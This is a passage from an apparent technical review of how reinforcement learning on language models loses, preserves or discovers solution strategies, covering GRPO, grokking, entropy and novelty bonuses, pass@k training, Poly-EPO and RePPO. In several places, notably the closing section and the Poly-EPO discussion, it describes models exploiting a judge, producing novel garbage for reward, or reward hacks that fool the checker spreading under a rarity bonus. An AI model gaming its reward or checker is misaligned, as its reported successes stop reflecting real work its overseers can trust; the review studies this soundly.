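Rejection fine-tuning produced many shortcuts too, but most of them broke the rules. The researchers explain this by how each method treats a faulty step inside a correct answer. Suppose n of G answers succeed, and a particular kind of step appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. The net push that GRPO gives to that step has the same sign as

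k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

Whether GRPO makes a step more or less common depends on the step's frequency among successful answers minus its frequency among failed ones. If two of four answers succeed, and a faulty shortcut appears in one success and both failures, the difference is ½ − 1 = −½, so GRPO makes the shortcut less common. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains the model to copy each successful answer whole, including the one with the faulty shortcut.

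The explanation is plausible, but it ignores interactions between steps, and the two methods differ in how they update the model. The explanation doesn't imply that filtered samples always fall behind. With unlimited samples and very small updates, both methods move the model in the same direction.

### The parts a model needs

Pretraining determined whether the model ever found the combined steps. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how strongly the pretraining chains favored steps that shorten the word. Stronger weighting made these steps more common and more likely to follow one another. Models pretrained with weak weighting never reliably learned to combine rules.

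To separate the two effects, the researchers made another dataset with as many shortening steps as one of the successful versions but fewer in a row. A model pretrained on it did about as badly as the one with weak weighting. The model therefore needed practice applying the rules in sequence, as well as knowledge of the individual rules.

In a second experiment, Qwen3-4B had to simplify logical circuits. The researchers first taught it to remove one gate at a time and then applied GRPO with a limit of 128 tokens. At four levels of difficulty, all of which required combining steps, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits within 16 attempts. The starting model rarely solved any within 1,024 attempts.

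The trained model also used a simplification that neither the worked examples nor the training problems had required, though it was close to what the model had practised. It correctly replaced "X or (Y xor Y)" with X in seven of nine circuits. Xor is true only when exactly one of its two inputs is true, so "Y xor Y" is always false. The model never replaced "(X and Y) or X" with X, which is equally valid but works differently.

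The model learned no new method in the finite-field arithmetic described earlier, where it could earn almost full reward with the two methods it already had. In the rewriting task, it could not earn full reward with single-rule steps, however well it carried them out.

### Does planning come after execution?

The rewriting experiment suggests that a model first becomes reliable at basic steps and then finds better ways to use them. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had proposed a similar order for ordinary reasoning in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*. They divided the tokens of each answer into planning tokens and execution tokens. Planning tokens belong to phrases that steer the solution, such as "let's try a different approach". Execution tokens are all the rest, including calculations and formatting. They identified the planning phrases with help from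 another language model.

Early in training, the models quickly became more certain of their execution tokens. Later, their planning phrases became more varied, answers grew longer, and accuracy continued to rise. Wang and colleagues conclude that better planning drives the later gains. They note that the two phases overlap and that the first can be short or absent in stronger models.

The evidence is correlational. Longer answers have room for more kinds of planning phrases, so the variety could grow as a side effect of length. A phrase such as "let's consider another case" also doesn't guarantee that the model is using a new method. In the rewriting task, the researchers could check that a new kind of step accomplished more than an old one.

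The greater variety of phrases and the loss of methods and openings described earlier can both be true. Wang and colleagues measured how varied the phrases were overall, while the earlier studies compared answers to the same problem. A model could use a wider range of phrases across all its answers and still approach each problem in fewer ways.

A model can learn to choose between methods before it gets better at executing them, as happened in the finite-field experiment. There the model already had both methods, whereas in the rewriting task it had to build the better method from steps it could perform reliably.

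### Reinforcement learning on half-trained models

If late strategies depend on parts learned in pretraining, reinforcement learning might fail on a model that has seen little text. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested this by pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them from mathematical text, and applying GRPO to copies saved during pretraining.

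After only 4 billion tokens, GRPO raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, and pass@32 rose as well. When the researchers first fine-tuned a copy on worked solutions, pass@32 rose during fine-tuning and then fell slightly during reinforcement learning. They argue that narrowing results largely from fine-tuning, because it shows the model solutions to the same problems and leaves less to discover.

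That can't be the whole explanation, because the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested had no such stage and still fell behind their base models. The number of attempts and the strength of the base model probably matter too. A model that solves 2% of problems in one attempt has room to solve many more within 32 attempts, while a stronger model may already solve most of the problems within its ability. Some of the improvement may also come from learning the answer format, since the half-trained models could not follow instructions reliably without examples in the prompt.

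Early success also depended on the random seed. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve, and the reported scores exclude them. Reinforcement learning helped less on harder problems from the MATH dataset. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to pretraining increased the gain considerably. A model four times as large started from a higher score but gained no more than the smaller one. Using more rollouts did not change the final result. As in the rewriting task, the pretraining data limited what reinforcement learning could achieve.

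### Grokking in supervised learning

The combined steps spread over thousands of iterations. Other late strategies seem to appear all at once. Researchers often compare these jumps to grokking, which Power, Burda and colleagues first described in supervised learning (*Grokking*, 2022).

"Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" describes experiments in which researchers trained a small transformer to fill in tables of arithmetic. In one experiment, they trained the network on half of the entries in a table for division modulo 97 and tested it on the other half. It answered the training entries almost perfectly within 1,000 steps but showed little sign of solving the test entries until about step 100,000. Its accuracy on those entries approached 100% only near step 1,000,000.

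During the long plateau, the network had a strategy that worked perfectly on its training data, which was to memorise the answers. A general method later replaced it. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the change as a competition between two circuits, meaning mechanisms inside the network that turn inputs into answers. Three conditions have to hold:

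- one circuit generalises to new examples and the other only memorises
- the general circuit is more efficient, so it gives equally confident answers with smaller parameters
- the network learns the general circuit more slowly

The displacement depends on weight decay, a penalty for large parameters. The network minimises

L = cross-entropy + (α/2) · ‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the parameters and α the strength of the penalty. Cross-entropy keeps falling as correct answers become more confident, so training continues to strengthen the circuits after every training answer is right. Weight decay opposes this by shrinking the parameters. The more efficient circuit gains more confidence for the same penalty, and so the network gradually shifts from memorising to the general method.

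The theory also predicts when the shift should reverse. Memorising takes larger parameters as the dataset grows, but a general method does not, so memorising should be more efficient below some critical dataset size. Varma and colleagues took a network that had learned the general method and continued training it on a much smaller dataset. It went back to memorising and failed on new examples. Near the critical size, one network's accuracy on new examples rose late in training, but only to 83%.

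Explicit weight decay is not always necessary for grokking. Power and colleagues found that it more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes they tried, but they used none in the million-step run. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) propose a different cause. They argue that training error and test error follow differently shaped curves as the overall size of the parameters changes, so a network can fit its training data with parameters of a size that generalises badly. Guided by this idea, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules and removed it from arithmetic tasks.

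### A jump after hundreds of steps near zero

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar-looking jump in reinforcement learning. The study used programming puzzles based on Manufactoria, a game in which the player sorts robots that carry strips of colored tape. The model had to write programs in a language invented for the study. In one family of puzzles, a program had to accept every tape containing a certain sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

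In one study, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. GRPO training did not improve the model when only programs that passed all tests earned a reward. When the reward was the share of tests passed, the model improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, but fewer than 0.01% of its programs passed every test.

The researchers then used the share of tests passed as a warm-up reward before switching to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 more steps, less than 1% of programs passed every test, but then the success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

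The warm-up mattered because it raised the number of successes from zero to a few. Each training step used 768 rollouts, so even a success rate of 0.01% would produce one working program about every 13 steps. Once successes appeared, the stricter reward favored complete solutions over programs that passed only some of the tests.

Sun and colleagues describe the jump as the moment the model discovers the key strategy. The curve alone doesn't establish this, because a strategy that the model already uses very rarely can produce the same shape. In the two-strategy toy problem, each success makes the model more likely to use the better strategy again. If that strategy starts at 0.1% and grows under the plain softmax gradient until it reaches 50%, it spends 89% of that time below 1%. With very large groups and GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the figure is 69%. To tell discovery from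 slow growth, researchers would have to check whether the few successful programs from the plateau already use the final method.

On a harder family of puzzles, the warm-up slightly raised the share of tests passed, but no program ever passed all the tests. Practice on related puzzles could replace the warm-up if it taught the right skills. The researchers trained the model on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally on the original puzzles. The model learned to solve nearly all the original puzzles after practising another kind of pattern matching, but made little progress after practising puzzles that treat the colors as digits of a number.

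In a separate experiment, the model wrote programs that simulate bouncing balls. It could already solve some of these problems, and its success rate jumped to about 70% near step 200 with no warm-up. After training, it solved 60% to 70% of some problems that combined skills it had practised separately, such as handling a moving box and gravity. It solved almost none that required a different kind of insight, such as recognising that a ball's path repeats exactly.

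### What could displace a strategy that earns full reward

In supervised grokking on arithmetic tables, a better strategy displaced an early one that already did almost perfectly in training. The jumps in Manufactoria did not replace a successful strategy, because the early programs earned almost no reward once the strict reward applied. The Manufactoria experiment therefore shows that a model can succeed suddenly after a long wait, but not that it can abandon a strategy that already works.

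It is therefore an open question what could displace an early strategy that earns full reward. The reward presumably can't, though none of these experiments tested this directly. Cross-entropy loss keeps updating the model on every example even after all the answers are right, but GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that are all correct, so it doesn't favor a strategy that would work better on new problems.

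Weight decay is probably too weak to cause grokking in a typical run. In most of their experiments, Power and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, which together shrink the parameters by 0.1% per step. Chen and colleagues used a learning rate of at most 0.000001 for 140 steps, so even a weight decay of 1 would shrink the parameters by only about 0.014% over the whole run. Their results resembled the first half of a grokking curve. From the fifth pass to the twentieth, success on the training problems rose from 69% to 77%, while accuracy on new problems stayed near 72%. The later rise in accuracy on new problems that completes a grokking curve did not appear, but 140 steps may be far too few to see it.

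A KL penalty would pull the model towards strategies that were common in the base model, whether or not they are better. The model could also switch by chance from one fully successful strategy to another, but chance would not favor the better one.

A more dependable way to displace the early strategy is to change the task so that the strategy no longer earns all the available reward. Harder problems or a length limit can do this. The token limit in the rewriting task did, which probably explains much of why combined steps replaced single-rule steps. Shorter solutions also leave fewer chances for mistakes, so they may have earned more reward even where single-rule steps fit within the limit.

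To find a better strategy, a model needs both reward it has not yet earned and the ability to reach that strategy. In the rewriting task, it could reach the strategy only after pretraining had given it practice in applying rules in sequence. In Manufactoria, it needed partial credit or practice on a related puzzle before it could earn the reward for complete success.

Researchers could separate these influences in the rewriting task by starting from the same pretrained model and raising the limit from 256 tokens until single-rule steps can solve every training problem. If combined steps still replace single-rule steps at about the same time, the main cause is not the extra reward from problems that single-rule steps can't solve within the original limit. A likely alternative is that the model makes fewer mistakes with combined steps. If the model continues to use mostly single-rule steps,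 researchers could lower the limit again late in training and measure how long combined steps take to appear. A longer delay than in the original run would mean that success with single-rule steps had made combined steps harder to find.

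## Training methods that keep rare strategies alive

In the rewriting task, a token limit created an incentive to find better strategies. Most tasks have no such limit, so researchers have tried changing the training algorithm. Some methods change which answers the model samples, some change how much each answer counts, and some train several models at once. A common approach is to keep the model's entropy high, but a model can lose strategies even while its entropy stays high.

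### Varied wording can hide a lost strategy

A token-level entropy bonus rewards the model for being uncertain about the next token, averaged over the answer. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, show what this average can miss. Among a model's valid correct answers, entropy splits exactly into two parts:

H(Y) = H(Z) + E[ H(Y | Z) ]

Y is the complete answer and Z is its strategy. H(Z) measures how evenly the model uses its strategies, and the other term measures how much the wording varies within each strategy.

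Suppose a model answers in code half the time and in words the other half, with 1,000 equally likely ways of writing each. Its entropy is ln 2 + ln 1,000, or 7.6 nats. If it stops answering in words and learns 2,000 equally likely ways of writing code, its entropy is still 7.6 nats.

Averaging entropy over tokens makes a lost strategy even harder to notice. An even choice between two strategies contributes 0.69 nats, or only 0.0023 nats per token in a 300-token answer, so slightly more varied phrasing can offset its loss. Lochab and colleagues also note that a model's next-token predictions can stay uncertain while its answers narrow to a few solutions.

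Yu, Li and Wu trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six methods, with one run of each. Higher entropy did not reliably accompany higher accuracy. One method drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its models solved 61% and 71% of MATH-500 problems. In all 12 trained models shown, token entropy was higher in wrong answers than in correct ones, so a general entropy bonus may partly reward the uncertainty that comes with being wrong.

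*Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. It compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained with an entropy bonus, against a model that had almost the same entropy because its training gave successes less weight.

| Training method | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 76.5 | 92.4 |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 75.8 | 89.0 |
| GRPO with less weight on successes | 77.2 | 94.5 |

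The entropy bonus often produced repetitive text. The exact scores need some caution, because the paper's main results give GRPO's pass@256 as 95.0.

Falling entropy can also be a sign of successful learning. Yu, Li and Wu point out that entropy falls when a model makes fewer mistakes or settles on one wording for a method, and neither removes a valid strategy. In *BODHI* (2026), reinforcement learning made models more certain in maze corridors with only one way forward, as it should. But the models also lost some variety between continuations with different meanings, so useful and possibly harmful narrowing can happen together.

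### Changing what the model samples

*Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that raising the sampling temperature, the simplest way to seek more varied answers, does not improve diversity on its own. In Countdown, a high temperature did recover some solutions, but it reduced accuracy.

Another approach is to prompt the model to try different methods. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (Punjwani and Goldblum, 2026) describes instruction-conditioned exploration, in which the model samples answers with extra instructions in the prompt. It then learns to give the correct ones without those instructions.

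Training can also reuse answers from earlier steps. *DyJR* (2026) anchors the policy to recently accepted answers, so a successful strategy can influence training for a while after the model stops sampling it. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks was 34.1%, compared with 29.8% for GRPO and 29.7% for GRPO with an entropy bonus. This comparison included only one setting of the bonus.

### Rewarding at least one success

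Pass@k training gives a set of k answers a reward of 1 if any of them is correct. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, derived each answer's advantage directly, so the trainer doesn't have to build the sets. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) prints the formula. If M of N rollouts are wrong, the average reward over all possible sets is

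R = 1 − C(M, k) / C(N, k)

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from M. A correct answer then gets an advantage of √((1 − R)/R), the same form as in GRPO but with R in place of the success rate. The wrong answers share an equal and opposite total. For eight rollouts and k = 4, this gives:

| Correct rollouts | GRPO: correct, wrong | Pass@4 training: correct, wrong |
|---|---|---|
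| 1 | +2.65, −0.38 | +1.00, −0.14 |
| 2 | +1.73, −0.58 | +0.52, −0.17 |
| 4 | +1.00, −1.00 | +0.12, −0.12 |
| 5 | +0.77, −1.29 | 0, 0 |

When five rollouts are correct, every set of four contains a success, so the group produces no update. Training therefore concentrates on hard problems and stops updating on easier ones before the model has mastered them.

Pass@k training protects variety only indirectly, because two correct answers get the same credit whether or not they use the same method. In the idealised case of two equally correct strategies, a smaller advantage slows learning and the loss of variety equally, so pass@k training would help mainly by stopping learning earlier.

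Chen, Qin and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained this way on puzzles kept improving in later training. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) extends the idea to graded rewards by scoring each set by its best answer. Neither version needs more rollouts than GRPO.

### Giving successes less weight

In GRPO, the total advantages of correct and wrong answers are equal in size and opposite in sign. If two of eight rollouts are correct, the totals are +3.46 and −3.46. Yu, Chen and colleagues divided the advantages of correct answers by ten, which makes the net total −3.12 in this example.

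That imbalance affects answers missing from the group. In a softmax policy with one logit per answer, the logit of a missing answer changes by −α · C · π, where α is the learning rate, C is the net total and π is the answer's probability. GRPO leaves this logit unchanged because C is zero. With C = −3.12, the logit rises whether the answer is right or wrong, but it rises a hundred times more for an answer with a probability of 1% than for one with 0.01%.

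Keeping the weight on successes this low is risky. In one of two runs with identical settings, training collapsed after about step 78, and the model failed every attempt on a growing number of problems. Yu, Chen and colleagues therefore propose A-GRAE, which multiplies the advantage of each correct answer by

min(1, ω/a)

where ω is the average reward in the current batch and a is a constant. They set a to 1 for mathematics, so successes count for 30% of their usual weight when the model solves 30% of its attempts. As the model improves, the weighting approaches that of GRPO. A-GRAE also shifts the emphasis from easy problems to harder ones during training.

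The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B in percent:

| Method | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.4 | 96.3 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 76.5 | 95.0 | 10.3 | 46.7 |
| Pass@k training | 76.2 | 96.2 | 10.8 | 56.4 |
| A-GRAE, reduced weight only | 77.6 | 97.0 | 11.0 | 60.0 |
| A-GRAE, complete | 78.3 | 96.5 | 11.3 | 56.7 |

Both methods improved on GRPO's pass@k at large k without a meaningful loss at pass@1, and A-GRAE adds almost no computation. On AIME 2025, a ten-point gain at pass@256 is only three problems out of thirty. These scores don't measure whether the models used more strategies.

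### Poly-EPO

To reward different methods, training has to recognise them. Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, use a language model as a judge that groups a problem's rollouts by strategy. A set of n answers then scores

f = (share of correct answers) × (number of different strategies / n)

Each rollout's advantage is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average score of all sets. For example, suppose a group has four rollouts and the trainer scores all six possible pairs:

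| Rollout | Average score of its pairs | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Code, correct | 0.67 | 0 |
| Code, correct | 0.67 | 0 |
| Words, correct | 0.83 | +0.17 |
| A third method, wrong | 0.50 | −0.17 |

The correct answer in words gets all the positive credit because it adds a strategy that the other correct answers lack.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 53,000 mathematics problems, using eight rollouts per prompt and all 70 possible sets of four rollouts. They report gains in pass@k of up to 20% on mathematics benchmarks. By 32 attempts per problem, the base model was starting to overtake the model trained with GRPO, while the model trained with Poly-EPO kept improving with more attempts. The number of strategies among correct answers fell after about 200 steps of GRPO but rose steadily with Poly-EPO.

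However, the same judge model that rewarded variety in training also counted the strategies, so some of the rise could come from answers that only looked different to the judge. Orney and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn to exploit the judge.

In two further tasks, a 1.7-billion-parameter model found more than five times as many successful strategies with Poly-EPO as with GRPO. But in one of these tasks, the model had to give any pair (x, y) that satisfies an equation such as y = x² + 3x + 7, and every different pair counted as a strategy, even though a model can produce many pairs by putting different numbers into the same method.

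The judge's instructions also determine which strategies count. They exclude guesses, gibberish, and solutions that use code. Excluding code would be a poor choice for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was more accurate with code than with words. Poly-EPO's main overhead is the judge, which has to read every rollout. The training itself ran for 850 steps on four H200 GPUs.

### Extra credit for rare correct answers

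Training can also give a bonus to individual rollouts that use a rare strategy. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) uses a judge to group rollouts by strategy and weights each rollout's advantage inversely to the size of its group. Suppose six of eight rollouts are correct, and five of those use code while one uses words. GRPO gives the rollout in words one sixth of the positive credit. If the weight is one divided by the group size, that rollout gets half.

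One method uses a judge to weaken the feedback loop that favors common strategies. UCPO is meant to do the same without a judge, but it can mistake unusual wording for an unusual method.

*Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies* describes an experiment in which a bonus for unusual word sequences could lower pass@1 in mathematics and encourage off-topic text. Punjwani and Goldblum had a similar problem when they rewarded novelty in every answer, because the model could earn more reward by producing novel garbage. They then gave the bonus only to correct answers, so that a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one.

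Even with this restriction, adding the bonus directly to DAPO slightly reduced math performance. It also lowered scores on tests of general abilities, which the reward did not measure.

A novelty bonus may be more stable than an entropy bonus. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) compared the two in a small experiment that trained models on puzzles. Models trained with either bonus reached a pass@32 of 28.0% on hard mathematics problems, but performance with the entropy bonus peaked at step 5 and then declined, while training with the novelty bonus remained stable through step 20. A full run took about 560 GPU-hours, so the researchers compared most designs only at the smaller scale.

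### A population of models pushed apart

Instead of making one model use several strategies, researchers can train several models to behave differently. Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from an objective that rewards each model's success and penalises similar pairs:

S = Σ f_i − Σ √(f_i f_j) · exp(−‖b_i − b_j‖² / ℓ²)

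Here f_i is the success of model i, b_i is a list of numbers describing its behavior, and ℓ sets how far apart the behavior of two models must be for them to count as different. The second sum runs over all pairs. Two identical models that each succeed 40% of the time score 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4, the same as one alone. Two models with the same success rate but very different behavior score almost 0.8.

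RePPO adds this repulsion as an extra term in each model's advantage. It keeps the task reward at full weight, because the exact objective can reward a model for getting worse at the task if that makes it more distinctive.

Researchers trained populations of five models from each of two base models and compared them with five independently trained models. The Vendi score estimates how many different behaviors a population has, here from 1 to 5. Pass@40 combines eight answers from each of the five models.

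| Base model | Training | Vendi score | Average pass@1 | Population pass@40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Independent | 1.04 | 0.423 | 0.713 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | RePPO | 1.85 | 0.413 | 0.715 |
| Granite-4.1-3B | Independent | 1.03 | 0.560 | 0.793 |
| Granite-4.1-3B | RePPO | 2.57 | 0.550 | 0.791 |

The populations became more varied without solving more problems, probably because the score mostly measured style. It was based on how much code, explicit checking, mathematical notation and list formatting the correct answers contained. One Qwen model included code in 92% of its solutions, but almost always after it had already solved the problem in words. On one example problem, about seating children in a row, all five Qwen models used the same method. On another, about the area of a triangle, four used Heron's formula and the fifth calculated the height. Hedayatian and colleagues conclude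 that the models differed mostly in presentation.

Repulsion can find better strategies when the description of each policy captures something that matters to the task. In the Atari game Seaquest, the researchers described each policy by its position on the screen. Independently trained policies stayed near the sea floor, but RePPO pushed some policies towards the surface. The best policy in each RePPO population averaged 3,382 points, compared with 1,907 for independent training.

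In the language model experiments, each population member was a small set of parameters added to a shared model, with its own network for estimating baselines. Training took about as much compute as five independent runs, and using the whole population later requires keeping all five sets of parameters.

### Letting a separate model explore

Punjwani and Goldblum also train several models, but keep only one. In their method, Exploration-Distillation, one or more explorer models train with the novelty bonus. A separate student model learns from up to 500 of their correct solutions per round and then trains with an ordinary reward. The student can therefore learn from what the explorers find without the damage the bonus causes.

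They tested this on two Qwen3 models and a 3-billion-parameter Ministral model. With the same number of reinforcement learning steps, the students did better than DAPO on both pass@1 and pass@64. One round of the method also gave higher average accuracy than four times as many steps of DAPO. In the standard setup, the explorers used 200 of the 300 steps and the student used the other 100.

The student sees only the shortest correct solution to each problem, so any variety in the methods it learns has to come from differences between problems. The novelty bonus measures how unfamiliar the model's internal activity is, which may reflect wording as well as method.

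### Preventing loss and finding something new

Most of these methods preserve strategies better than they recover them. A rarity bonus, however large, has no effect until the strategy appears in a correct rollout. Pass@k training has the same limitation. Resetting the reference policy also works best before a strategy becomes rare.

Recovering a lost strategy usually requires changing what the model samples. Trainers could give the model the opening of an answer that uses the strategy, or draw some answers from an earlier checkpoint. Both methods recovered solutions in Countdown. Replaying stored answers can also help if the strategy disappeared recently enough that answers using it are still in storage.

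Finding a strategy that the base model almost never produces is even harder. Poly-EPO can reward an unsuccessful attempt at a new method, which might keep the method in use until the model learns to carry it out. But if every rollout fails, every set scores zero and the model learns nothing. The explorers' novelty bonus also requires a correct answer. For problems with no successes, there is stronger evidence for partial credit or practice on suitable easier problems.

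### Rare strategies can be bad ones

Rewarding unsuccessful attempts can also preserve methods that will never work. Suppose seven of eight rollouts solve a problem by the same method, and the eighth tries a different one and fails. With sets of four, Poly-EPO gives the failed answer an advantage of +0.06 and each correct answer −0.01. GRPO would give the failed answer −2.65, strongly discouraging it. Orney and colleagues intend this optimism, but it helps only if the new method can eventually succeed.

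RePPO preserved a bad habit in a similar way. The Qwen model that added code could not run it, so it also predicted the output, and its predictions were right only about half the time. This model accounted for most of its population's drop in pass@1.

A rarity bonus limited to correct answers avoids rewarding failures, but it can still reward hacks that fool the checker. If the one answer written in words in the earlier example were a reward hack, weighting by group size would raise its share of the positive credit from one sixth to one half. The bonus could therefore help a hack spread while it is still uncommon, and might undo some of the delay gained from a safer order of training problems.
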